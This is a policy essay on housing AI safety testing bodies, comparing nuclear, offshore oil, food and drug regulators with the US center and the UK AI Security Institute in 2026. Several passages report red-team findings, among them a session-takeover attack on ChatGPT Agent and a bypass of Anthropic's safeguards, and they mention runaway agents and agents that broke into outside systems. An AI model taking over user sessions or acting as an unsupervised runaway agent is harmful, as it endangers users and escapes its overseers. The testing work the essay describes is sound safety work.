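The US center has always been part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business grow. The UK institute spent its first years in a ministry that was also trying to help Britain profit from AI. Governments once had similar arrangements for nuclear power, offshore oil and food, then took safety away from the officials who promoted the industry. Most of those safety bodies could give companies orders, which AI testers usually can't, so their history is a better guide to the pressures inside such a ministry than to the right design for an AI body.

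### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. So the same commissioners had to protect the public without writing rules so strict that a new industry couldn't grow.

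During the 1960s critics attacked the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants as too weak. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts doubted its standards for emergency reactor cooling. The commission had tried to manage the conflict internally by putting separate officials in charge of development and regulation in 1961 and moving their staffs to different places in 1963. But both officials still answered to the same commissioners, and in 1973 the commission itself asked Congress to separate the two functions by law.

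President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. The development work went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

Congress created the separate regulator without waiting for a disaster, which is unusual. The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, at Three Mile Island, happened four years later under that regulator. Nilsen (2026) notes in *Trump has undermined the agency* that the accident had only very minor effects on health, and that the reforms afterward included a separate enforcement office inside the NRC. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since. Many experts credit strict regulation, but nobody knows how the old commission would have done over the same years.

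### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines, but it had the same weakness because it had started inside an agency that was also meant to help the industry.

*Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) describes how NISA handled earthquake safety at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their old plants against them. In 2009 the plant's owner, TEPCO, submitted interim reports showing that four of its reactors had very limited protection. It then decided internally to postpone the final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant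 needed reinforcement but quietly accepted the delay and let TEPCO decide what to do. When the earthquake and tsunami struck in March 2011, TEPCO had not reinforced three of the reactors.

The guidelines also ignored the possibility of a long power failure, so TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for one when the plant lost power, the first step toward the meltdowns.

NISA's place in the industry ministry was only part of the problem. The regulator also had no legal power to make old plants meet new standards, because ministers and officials had never created it. An equally timid regulator in a different ministry would have lacked it too.

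Kurokawa chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, which interviewed more than 1,000 people. It concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that the regulator, NISA, had served the industry instead of the public. According to beSpacific's *Report*, the inquiry traced the root causes to organizations and rules, not to the incompetence of particular people. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations, which mostly agreed that oversight had been weak. Because their sponsors distrusted one another, this agreement is more convincing than any single investigation's finding.

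In September 2012 the government replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the Environment Ministry, and from July 2013 old plants had to meet new standards. Kurokawa and Ninomiya still called the changes cosmetic. They thought the authority lacked independence and transparency, and that parliament had done little to monitor it. Kurokawa may be a harsh critic, because he was judging whether officials had followed his own inquiry's advice. International inspectors found in 2016 that the authority's staff could not move freely enough inside plants. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, which a captured regulator probably would not have done.

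Some critics also think the authority is too remote. In its ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) objected to "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. The commission contrasts this with setting a goal, such as preventing harm to residents, and letting operators work out how to reach it. Regulating by goals requires more conversation with operators, which a regulator afraid of another scandal may not want. AI testers could face the same problem if developers learn to pass a fixed list of tests.

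### Offshore oil

In 1982 James Watt, the US interior secretary, merged the collection of oil and gas revenue with the regulation of drilling. The resulting Minerals Management Service (MMS) also leased seabed to oil companies. More drilling meant more money for the government. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

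The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found in the agency's own records that MMS had accepted a BP oil spill plan that listed walruses as a Gulf of Mexico species and didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years before the disaster, a consultant had warned that the device for sealing a runaway well might fail in deep water, but MMS required no changes. The agency had also suppressed warnings from its own scientists.

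The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and spilled several million barrels of oil. Bob Graham, co-chairman of the commission that investigated the disaster, said the conflict inside the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. But KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) reports that he also called the regulators "consistently outmatched". The commission wanted the government to pay enough to attract first-rate technical staff. ARCUS notes that the agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling.

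MMS lacked some basic rules, including one requiring a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a sealed well is leaking. The rig's crew ran one anyway but misread it. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the commission's view that the blame was "best not assigned to MMS alone". An underfunded and outmatched regulator would probably have missed much of this whichever ministry it belonged to.

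About a month after the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would divide the agency. By October 2011, separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety. The commission called an early stage of the split a significant improvement but said deeper problems remained. According to Snow's *Spill panel*, it wanted a safety agency with political autonomy and its own expertise. All three offices stayed under the interior secretary, who could still want more drilling.

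Christopher Carrigan, who studies how governments organize regulators, doubts that the merger explains the failure. In *Reform in Real Time*, he argues that politicians and the public had gradually come to care more about producing oil and less about the risks of drilling. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same Congress and voters. MMS was also less unified than people usually assume, since many of its revenue staff worked in Colorado and its Gulf regulators worked in Louisiana. His argument is a plausible explanation for the agency's general leniency, but it is less convincing for the suppressed warnings, because managers with no leases to sell would have had less reason to hide them.

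### Beef and the agriculture ministry

In 1986 British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, BSE, which spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. The agriculture ministry was responsible for helping farmers and the food industry, and also for protecting the people who ate their products. For years ministers and officials assured the public that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal form of the disease from cattle. The human form eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

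The New Statesman blamed the ministry's double role and said that the ministry gave consumers little consideration. The official inquiry, which reported in October 2000, largely rejected this explanation and found no policy of favoring farmers over consumers. According to the Health Foundation, the inquiry also concluded that the government had not lied, but that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. Officials had thought the risk to people was remote and had worried mostly about causing a panic.

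The inquiry's account is more troubling for AI bodies than one of corruption would be, because officials can lean toward an industry without noticing. Officials who work with farmers every day see clearly what a panic would do to them, but find it hard to picture the possible victims of a disease nobody yet understands. The resulting bias doesn't require a policy of favoring the industry, so an inquiry that looks for such a policy won't find one.

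The government had already opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. The agency was headed by a board instead of a minister and had a legal right to publish its advice. Just Food reported that the agency said it would never again withhold vital information about food risks and would admit uncertainty. Its board discussed the inquiry's findings at a public meeting.

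An agency that meets in public and can publish its advice is a clear improvement on the old ministry. But in 2010 ministers moved some of its work on nutrition and labeling back to government departments. When horsemeat turned up in beef products in 2013, some local officials and companies were unsure who was responsible. The new agency also did nothing to change how the agriculture ministry handled animal disease. After foot-and-mouth disease spread through British farms in 2001, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the inquiry, complained that the people in charge had overlooked its advice. He feared the 16-volume report would become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food.

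### Can a separate regulator become too cautious?

Supporters of nuclear power say that splitting the Atomic Energy Commission replaced one bias with another. A safety regulator is blamed for an accident but not for the clean electricity lost when it rejects a plant. The Mackinac Center's *Trump's (other) nuclear option* claims that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked "almost entirely to prevent or delay" new nuclear capacity.

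The earlier formula for delaying an AI model, D/(M + D), can describe both biases. If releasing a dangerous product does nine times as much harm (M) as delaying a safe one (D), officials should delay when the probability of danger is above 10 percent. Officials who promote the industry and count a third of M would delay only above 25 percent. Officials who answer only for safety and count a fifth of D would delay above about 2 percent. Moving a regulator out of a ministry that promotes the industry could therefore replace too few delays with too many.

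The record of new plants seems to support the critics, though the dates don't fit their theory very well. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), notes that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. But the earlier period includes the NRC's first three years, so construction permits didn't stop when the regulator became separate. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that some experts blame the slow pace on the cost of financing a multibillion-dollar project. The Mackinac Center itself says that Three Mile Island effectively killed the industry's growth. If so, strict safety rules may have been in the industry's interest.

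Both Republicans and Democrats have criticized the NRC as too cautious. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed. It directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. This was a mild correction, since Congress asked the regulator to consider the drawbacks of delay but left it separate from the agency that develops reactors.

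Trump's order went much further. It said that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and called for staff cuts. The order restored, without a new law, something close to the duty to promote nuclear power that Congress had removed half a century earlier.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. He was the first NRC commissioner to be fired by a president. That summer Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Energy Department, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported that the agency had lost 510 employees and hired 59 in the 16 months to May 2026.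 Nilsen describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40 percent.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the idea that the agency has given up its judgment. He told senators there would be no "rubber-stamping", and in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) he defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that growing demand for power requires faster licensing. Brett Rampal, a nuclear strategist at a consultancy, told ProPublica that the agency had been "frozen in time". They could be right that the NRC was too slow. But speeding up a regulator while it loses its most experienced people is risky, and a reactor reviewed carelessly in 2026 may run for years before anything goes wrong.

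The separation between promoter and regulator is also weakening in technical work. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies support their license applications with test data from Energy and War Department projects, according to Newsroom America. Reusing data from sound experiments saves time, but the Energy Department wants these reactors to succeed. When senators asked Nieh how the NRC would check the quality of such data, he didn't answer directly.

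Excess caution is less of a risk for AI safety bodies as long as they only report what they find, because they don't set the threshold and so can't set it too low. They may still overstate a danger, because people will remember testers for the dangers they missed, not for their false alarms.

### Dual mandates that nobody investigates

Governments seldom hold large inquiries into agencies where nothing went wrong. Suppose 100 dangerous industries each have a safety body, and 80 of those bodies also promote their industry. If every industry has the same 5 percent chance of a disaster, there will be about five disasters, about four of them in industries whose safety body also promotes them. Investigators will then find a conflict of interest in about four of the five disasters, even though the conflict did not affect the risk.

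France built most of its reactors while its safety inspectors worked inside the industry ministry, and it has had no accident on the scale of Fukushima. Flying in the United States became much safer while the aviation regulator still had a legal duty to promote the industry. A fair comparison has to include both cases, although neither proves that the arrangement was harmless.

*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012) compared 144 American federal agencies, whether or not they had been in trouble. It used only the results portion of the White House budget office grades that Lewis used. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. The estimate was about the same when the comparison was between agencies in the same department.

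Mixed agencies seem to perform worse, but not in the way most inquiries suggest. If promotion had crowded out safety, their regulatory work should have scored lower than their other work, but it scored slightly higher, at 49.0 compared with 48.2. Confusion may be a better explanation than bias. In mixed agencies, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. This difference is small and probably accounts for only part of the gap in performance.

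The study is limited as evidence about promotion because it counted an agency as mixed if it had any regulatory program and any other kind of program, including research or grants. Many of these agencies weren't promoting the industry they regulated, so the average may understate the effect in those that were. The grades also measured whether programs met their goals, which is very different from measuring the risk of a meltdown.

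Carrigan argues that combining roles can still be the better choice when the work needs close coordination. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely suited to overseeing large banks. Supporters of the existing arrangement added that close contact with banks helped the Fed set monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Fed but moved consumer protection to a new bureau with no other job.

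### The Commerce Department and Britain's former science ministry

So far, national security and White House politics have interfered with the center's work more visibly than the Commerce Department's duty to promote business. If the department behaved like the old agriculture ministry, its leaders would play down problems in American models to protect sales. But the department itself restricted exports of Anthropic's models, the most damaging step any government took against an American AI company in 2026. White House officials who worried about hackers and weapons gave the order to stop publishing evaluations.

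The duty could still matter later. In its June 2025 statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the center the tasks of helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards" and resisting burdensome foreign rules. If the center found that a leading American model helps beginners attack power grids, European regulators could cite that finding as a reason for strict rules, which the center is supposed to argue against. Its staff would recognize this conflict even without an instruction from the secretary.

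The department also controls what the public learns about the center's dealings with companies. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders therefore have little chance of noticing whether the center is lenient with American companies.

But housing the center in the department has some advantages. The center works alongside people who write technical standards and people who control exports, and both groups can use its results. Its conflict of interest is also less direct than that of MMS, which collected money from the companies it regulated, whereas the center doesn't earn more when AI companies do.

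Britain's case is closer to BSE. The science ministry wanted hospitals, schools and firms to adopt AI, so its ministers had reason to sound reassuring. Yet the institute published its alarming results on Mythos while it was still in that ministry, and the technology secretary helped to spread the warning. A flaw in a product that the ministry was urging hospitals to buy would have been a harder test.

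### Other possible hosts

Every host has another job, and its leaders will find some results awkward. The table compares the options suggested for the two countries by which results those would be.

| Host | Main advantage | Finding its leaders would least want to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce or technology ministry | Close contact with industry | A serious flaw in a leading domestic product |
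| Energy Department | National laboratories and nuclear secrets | A flaw in a partner company's model |
| War Department | Knowledge of military uses | A flaw in a system the armed forces rely on |
| State Department | Negotiators who can use the findings abroad | A result that weakens the country's bargaining position |
| Cabinet office or White House | Quick access to the head of government | A result that contradicts the head of government |
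| Standalone agency | No other policy to defend | Evidence that AI is less dangerous than it has claimed |

The Energy Department probably has the strongest technical case. Its laboratories already handle nuclear weapons secrets and have some of the world's most powerful computers. But Transformer notes that the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the companies are its partners as well as subjects of testing. One of the department's predecessors was the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that developed nuclear power, and in 2025 and 2026 the department was trying to get reactors built quickly, in part to supply AI data centers. Cohen's remark about the NRC suggests that some department officials treat independent safety staff poorly.

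The War Department understands military risks but is also a large customer. Its leaders would have a reason to keep a model's flaws secret, and sometimes a good reason, because an enemy could exploit them. Hospitals and banks that use the same model would then not learn about the flaws. Companies might also hesitate to show unreleased models to a buyer that was recently in a dispute with Anthropic.

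The State Department would be an odd place for people who run computer experiments. It could use their findings in talks with China or the European Union, but diplomats usually want to choose when to reveal a fact, and test reports are most useful when published promptly. It might be better to house the testers elsewhere and lend a few of them to the negotiators.

A cabinet office has no industry of its own to promote, which was a good reason for moving the UK institute there. But its agenda is the prime minister's. That has meant more attention to AI's dangers under Burnham, and it could mean less under a successor who wants faster growth. A ministry's bias is at least more predictable, so outsiders know what to look for.

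A standalone agency avoids most of these conflicts but is expensive at a small scale, because it needs its own lawyers, security officers, recruiters and secure computers. If these cost $4 million a year, they would take 40 percent of the $10 million that Congress regularly gives the US center, but only 4 percent of the $100 million that Obernolte has suggested. The agency would also need supporters in Congress, since no cabinet secretary would defend its budget. The NRC has been a separate agency since 1975 and survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s, but its separate status did not keep Hanson from losing his job.

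Moving an AI safety body would also interrupt its work. The Interior Department took until October 2011, almost a year and a half after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, to finish dividing the Minerals Management Service, and many of the employees kept doing similar jobs. AI developers can release several new models in that time, and testers would have to examine them while their managers negotiated over offices, contracts and security clearances.

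## Dependence on companies for models, staff and money

An AI safety body's testers need both models owned by private companies and colleagues who learned the work there, whichever ministry houses the body. A company can use these needs to influence the testers without bribes or threats.

Suppose an institute finds a flaw in a company's model, and describing it bluntly would be worth 4 units more to the public than describing it mildly. The institute also expects to test ten more of the company's models, with each test worth 3 units, or 30 in total. If the director thinks bluntness adds more than about a 13 percent risk of losing that access, the mild version looks better, even if nobody at the company has complained. If each test were worth 6 units, a risk of about 7 percent would be enough. The institute therefore has the most to lose from offending the companies that help it most, and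 even a director who cares only about public safety could choose the mild version.

### What companies show the testers

No law specifies what a developer must show the UK institute before a release, so the two sides agree on this themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented, because AI companies set them ad hoc for different users.

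A test usually starts when the company lets the institute send questions and tasks to an unreleased model. The testers run automated checks for dangerous abilities, and specialists try to get around the safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which can strengthen the safeguards and ask them to try again. The company then decides whether and when to release the model.

Some companies give testers considerable access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. But according to The New York Times, the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models. This makes good scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on exercises that resemble the institute's tests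 may score well only because of that practice.

Outsiders can't easily find out which companies cooperate. A minister said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, a figure that combines tests before and after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

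This secrecy makes it easier for a developer to refuse the institute access, because the most immediate penalty would be embarrassment, and the government can't embarrass a company over a model without discussing it. Refusing breaks no law, though the developer loses free testing by people it would struggle to hire and gives MPs another argument for legislation. In 2024, after reports that the institute could not get some models before release, a Commons committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, as Rowe describes in *MPs on AI*. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* notes that companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit only six months earlier.

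### Flaws found and fixed

The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. In a review that MLex summarized, its testers could still get past every model's safeguards, but it took them 40 times longer than it once had. The companies' defenses have clearly improved, though it is hard to say how much they would have improved without the institute's work.

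A few cases are specific enough to show an effect. OpenAI reported that the US center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session and impersonate the user, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which government testers found a way to defeat the company's safeguards on almost any subject. Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of only blocking that method.

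These accounts are good evidence that cooperation makes products safer, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because the companies wrote them and had a strong incentive to choose flaws they had already fixed. Nobody has published a list of the findings that companies rejected or left for later.

The institute's best evidence of its independence from companies is its August 2026 report on the runaway agents. According to The Indian Express, the report named the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies would presumably have preferred less attention. But the institute was also explaining its own failure to watch the agents, and Narayan, the AI minister, pointed out that the public couldn't use the versions it had tested. A report on a dangerous flaw in a best-selling product would do a developer more harm.

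### The autumn 2026 interruption

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies.

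De Zoete, the institute's director, explained the gap in a letter to Byrne's committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model, and that the institute still spoke to the company every day. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that he pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had let the institute test before its release in late August. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another passage, in which he said the institute could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". That was a fair defense, since testers can follow the technology without access to every model. The letter was also very polite about Anthropic, which had just withheld one of the most capable hacking models in the world.

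On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials who told the US center to stop publishing. An unnamed senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

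There was a real security concern behind this. AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, including an Australian government health portal, and officials may have wanted time to repair weaknesses at home before more people could use the newest models. But the official's claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing it. Outsiders couldn't check, because the administration kept its framework for reviewing models confidential. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump to publish the framework.

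The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on the day of the new releases and was promoting the institute as a leader in international AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US had made the request, though the government played down its importance. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1.

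On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* attributes the reversal to his lobbying. Narayan was cautious about how long it would last. The Indian Express reported him as saying that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

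The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least six weeks, and Narayan did not say whether the institute had since received that model. If the reports about the September 22 releases were right, access in October also came too late for the institute to find flaws in three models before the public could use them.

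Anthropic probably didn't withhold Mythos 5.1 in September to punish the institute for its embarrassing August report on Mythos 5. The same report embarrassed OpenAI, which shared Astra a few weeks later, and Anthropic withheld its model from every other foreign organization too. But someone at the institute could still suspect a connection, and a tester who does may soften their next report.

### Would a legal right of access have helped?

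A British law would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 for testing. Parliament could most easily make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic wasn't offering this one there. The European Union's AI Office already has a similar power. It can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The fine is a serious threat to a company with European customers for the model, but not to one that keeps the model in the United States.

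Whether British law can make companies cooperate with the institute over models on sale in Britain depends largely on how firmly Washington objects. In September Washington only made a request, so a company that wanted to cooperate could have answered that British law left it no choice, much as a director with a duty to publish can answer a minister. That answer would be much weaker against a formal American order. Anthropic would not have broken the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to avoid a British fine. Those restrictions applied even to the company's own foreign employees inside the United States, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

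A right of access would help more with a company that was simply reluctant. The companies disagree about whether they want such rules. At a hearing on October 13, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI told Byrne's committee that voluntary commitments were not enough, while Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards and Meta's praised Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, confirmed at the same hearing that the regime was voluntary "for the moment". Narayan's announcement the day before had not changed that. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

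A minister apparently restored access by talking to another government. This supports political engagement, because even an institute with perfect legal protection from ministers would have needed one to call Washington. But the help may have a drawback, because if the institute's access depends partly on good relations between London and Washington, British diplomats have a reason to worry about its reports on American companies. Countries with less influence in Washington are in an even weaker position. A South Korean official told MLex that American control over releases such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

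### Testers who used to work for the companies

National AI safety bodies also depend on people who have worked at the few firms that build frontier models. These people know which safeguards developers tend to add in a hurry and which test results look suspiciously good.

The appointment of Collin Burns to run the US center shows why it is difficult to hire researchers from AI companies. His research at OpenAI and Anthropic was presumably the main reason to hire him, but he reportedly lost the job within days because he had worked at Anthropic. Ordinary ethics rules could have dealt with the conflict less drastically. A federal official normally has to stay out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. But under that rule, Burns might have had to let a deputy handle Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June, which was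 probably the center's most important case of the year.

People also move from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sunak, who founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff in Downing Street, now represents Anthropic in Europe and gave evidence at the same October hearing as de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser. There is no sign that anyone did favors, but when the institute wants a model from Anthropic, its director can call a former colleague. He would probably also find it harder to publish a harsh report about that colleague's company than about a stranger's.

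Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether officials who hope for a job in industry go easy on it. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases was the best way to impress a future employer. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that more American bank regulators left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, which is not what one would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency.

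*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Similarly, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave better ratings to their future employers.

The difference may depend on who is hiring. The law firms that recruit SEC lawyers are usually not the companies those lawyers were suing, whereas patent examiners and credit analysts had judged the work of their future employers. AI testers are more like the examiners and analysts, since their most likely private employer is a company whose models they have tested. But these companies also pay well for people who can break models, so finding an impressive jailbreak can help a tester get hired. A tester who wants to work for a developer therefore has reason to look hard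 for flaws and to describe them tactfully in public. If testers act this way, their private reports to companies would be more informative than their public ones.

### Rules for conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. An institute can publish where its testers used to work, what shares they own and whether they are negotiating for another job. Readers can then give a report less weight, but they can't know how much less. Disclosure also does little about a conflict that almost all the staff share.

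Divestment removes the financial interest, but it doesn't change whom someone trusts. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he began working for the government. The company's value was about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 it was heading for $900 billion, according to The New York Times. That is a 225-fold increase, although an early investor would have gained less because the company kept issuing new shares. Few people would give up that much, and employees of private companies can't always sell their shares when they want to.

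Recusal lets experts keep their jobs but stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. It works well when there are many firms and the expert has ties to only one. AI has so few leading developers that a tester with ties to Anthropic who sits out every Anthropic evaluation still has a conflict when judging OpenAI, because a bad report on OpenAI helps Anthropic.

Britain had an argument about this in September 2026, after Anthropic hired Matt Clifford for a global lobbying role while he was chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Clifford had also helped design the institute's predecessor. The government at first let him keep both jobs, and Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any ARIA business that concerned the company, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He resigned from ARIA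 within days of the news. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked whether ministers thought any conflict was too large for recusal, and how they would keep him from sharing commercially valuable information (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The second question is harder, because recusal wouldn't remove what he already knew. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so its chair could learn what Anthropic's rivals were planning without voting on anything.

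Cooling-off rules apply to people who have already left government. Former British ministers normally may not lobby the government for two years. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that Sunak had seen sensitive information in office and might give the company unfair access to government. A lobbying ban reduces the risk of unfair access more than the risk from sensitive information, and most testers who join companies aren't hired to lobby.

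A ban on working for a developer in any role would be stronger but could ruin recruitment. If a researcher leaves a company to spend two years at the institute, and then has to wait another year without pay before returning, she gives up three years of company salary instead of two. The institute could pay her during the wait, but that would spend part of its budget on people who no longer test anything. Officials also find ways around such rules. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, studied American restrictions that apply only above a certain salary, and found that an unusually large number of federal employees earned just less than that.

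Divestment and a short ban on working on a former employer's models seem worthwhile for AI testers. A long ban on future jobs probably isn't, at least while the institutes are so short of people. It would help more to have a second team with different former employers check any report before the company sees it.

### Drug companies that pay for their own reviews

Taxpayers fund the UK institute, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of its Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on controlling AI. If governments wanted companies to pay for testing more generally, they could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

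In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs. Companies and patients had complained about slow decisions, so the agency promised in return to decide most applications within 12 months, or six months for priority drugs. A company pays the fee, now more than $4 million for a full application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't buy a favorable decision. But the law on fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Fees now cover well over half of what the FDA spends on regulating drugs for people, so it can't easily leave those talks without an agreement.

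*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before its review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later.

| Later problem | Odds compared with other approvals | Range of uncertainty |
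| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

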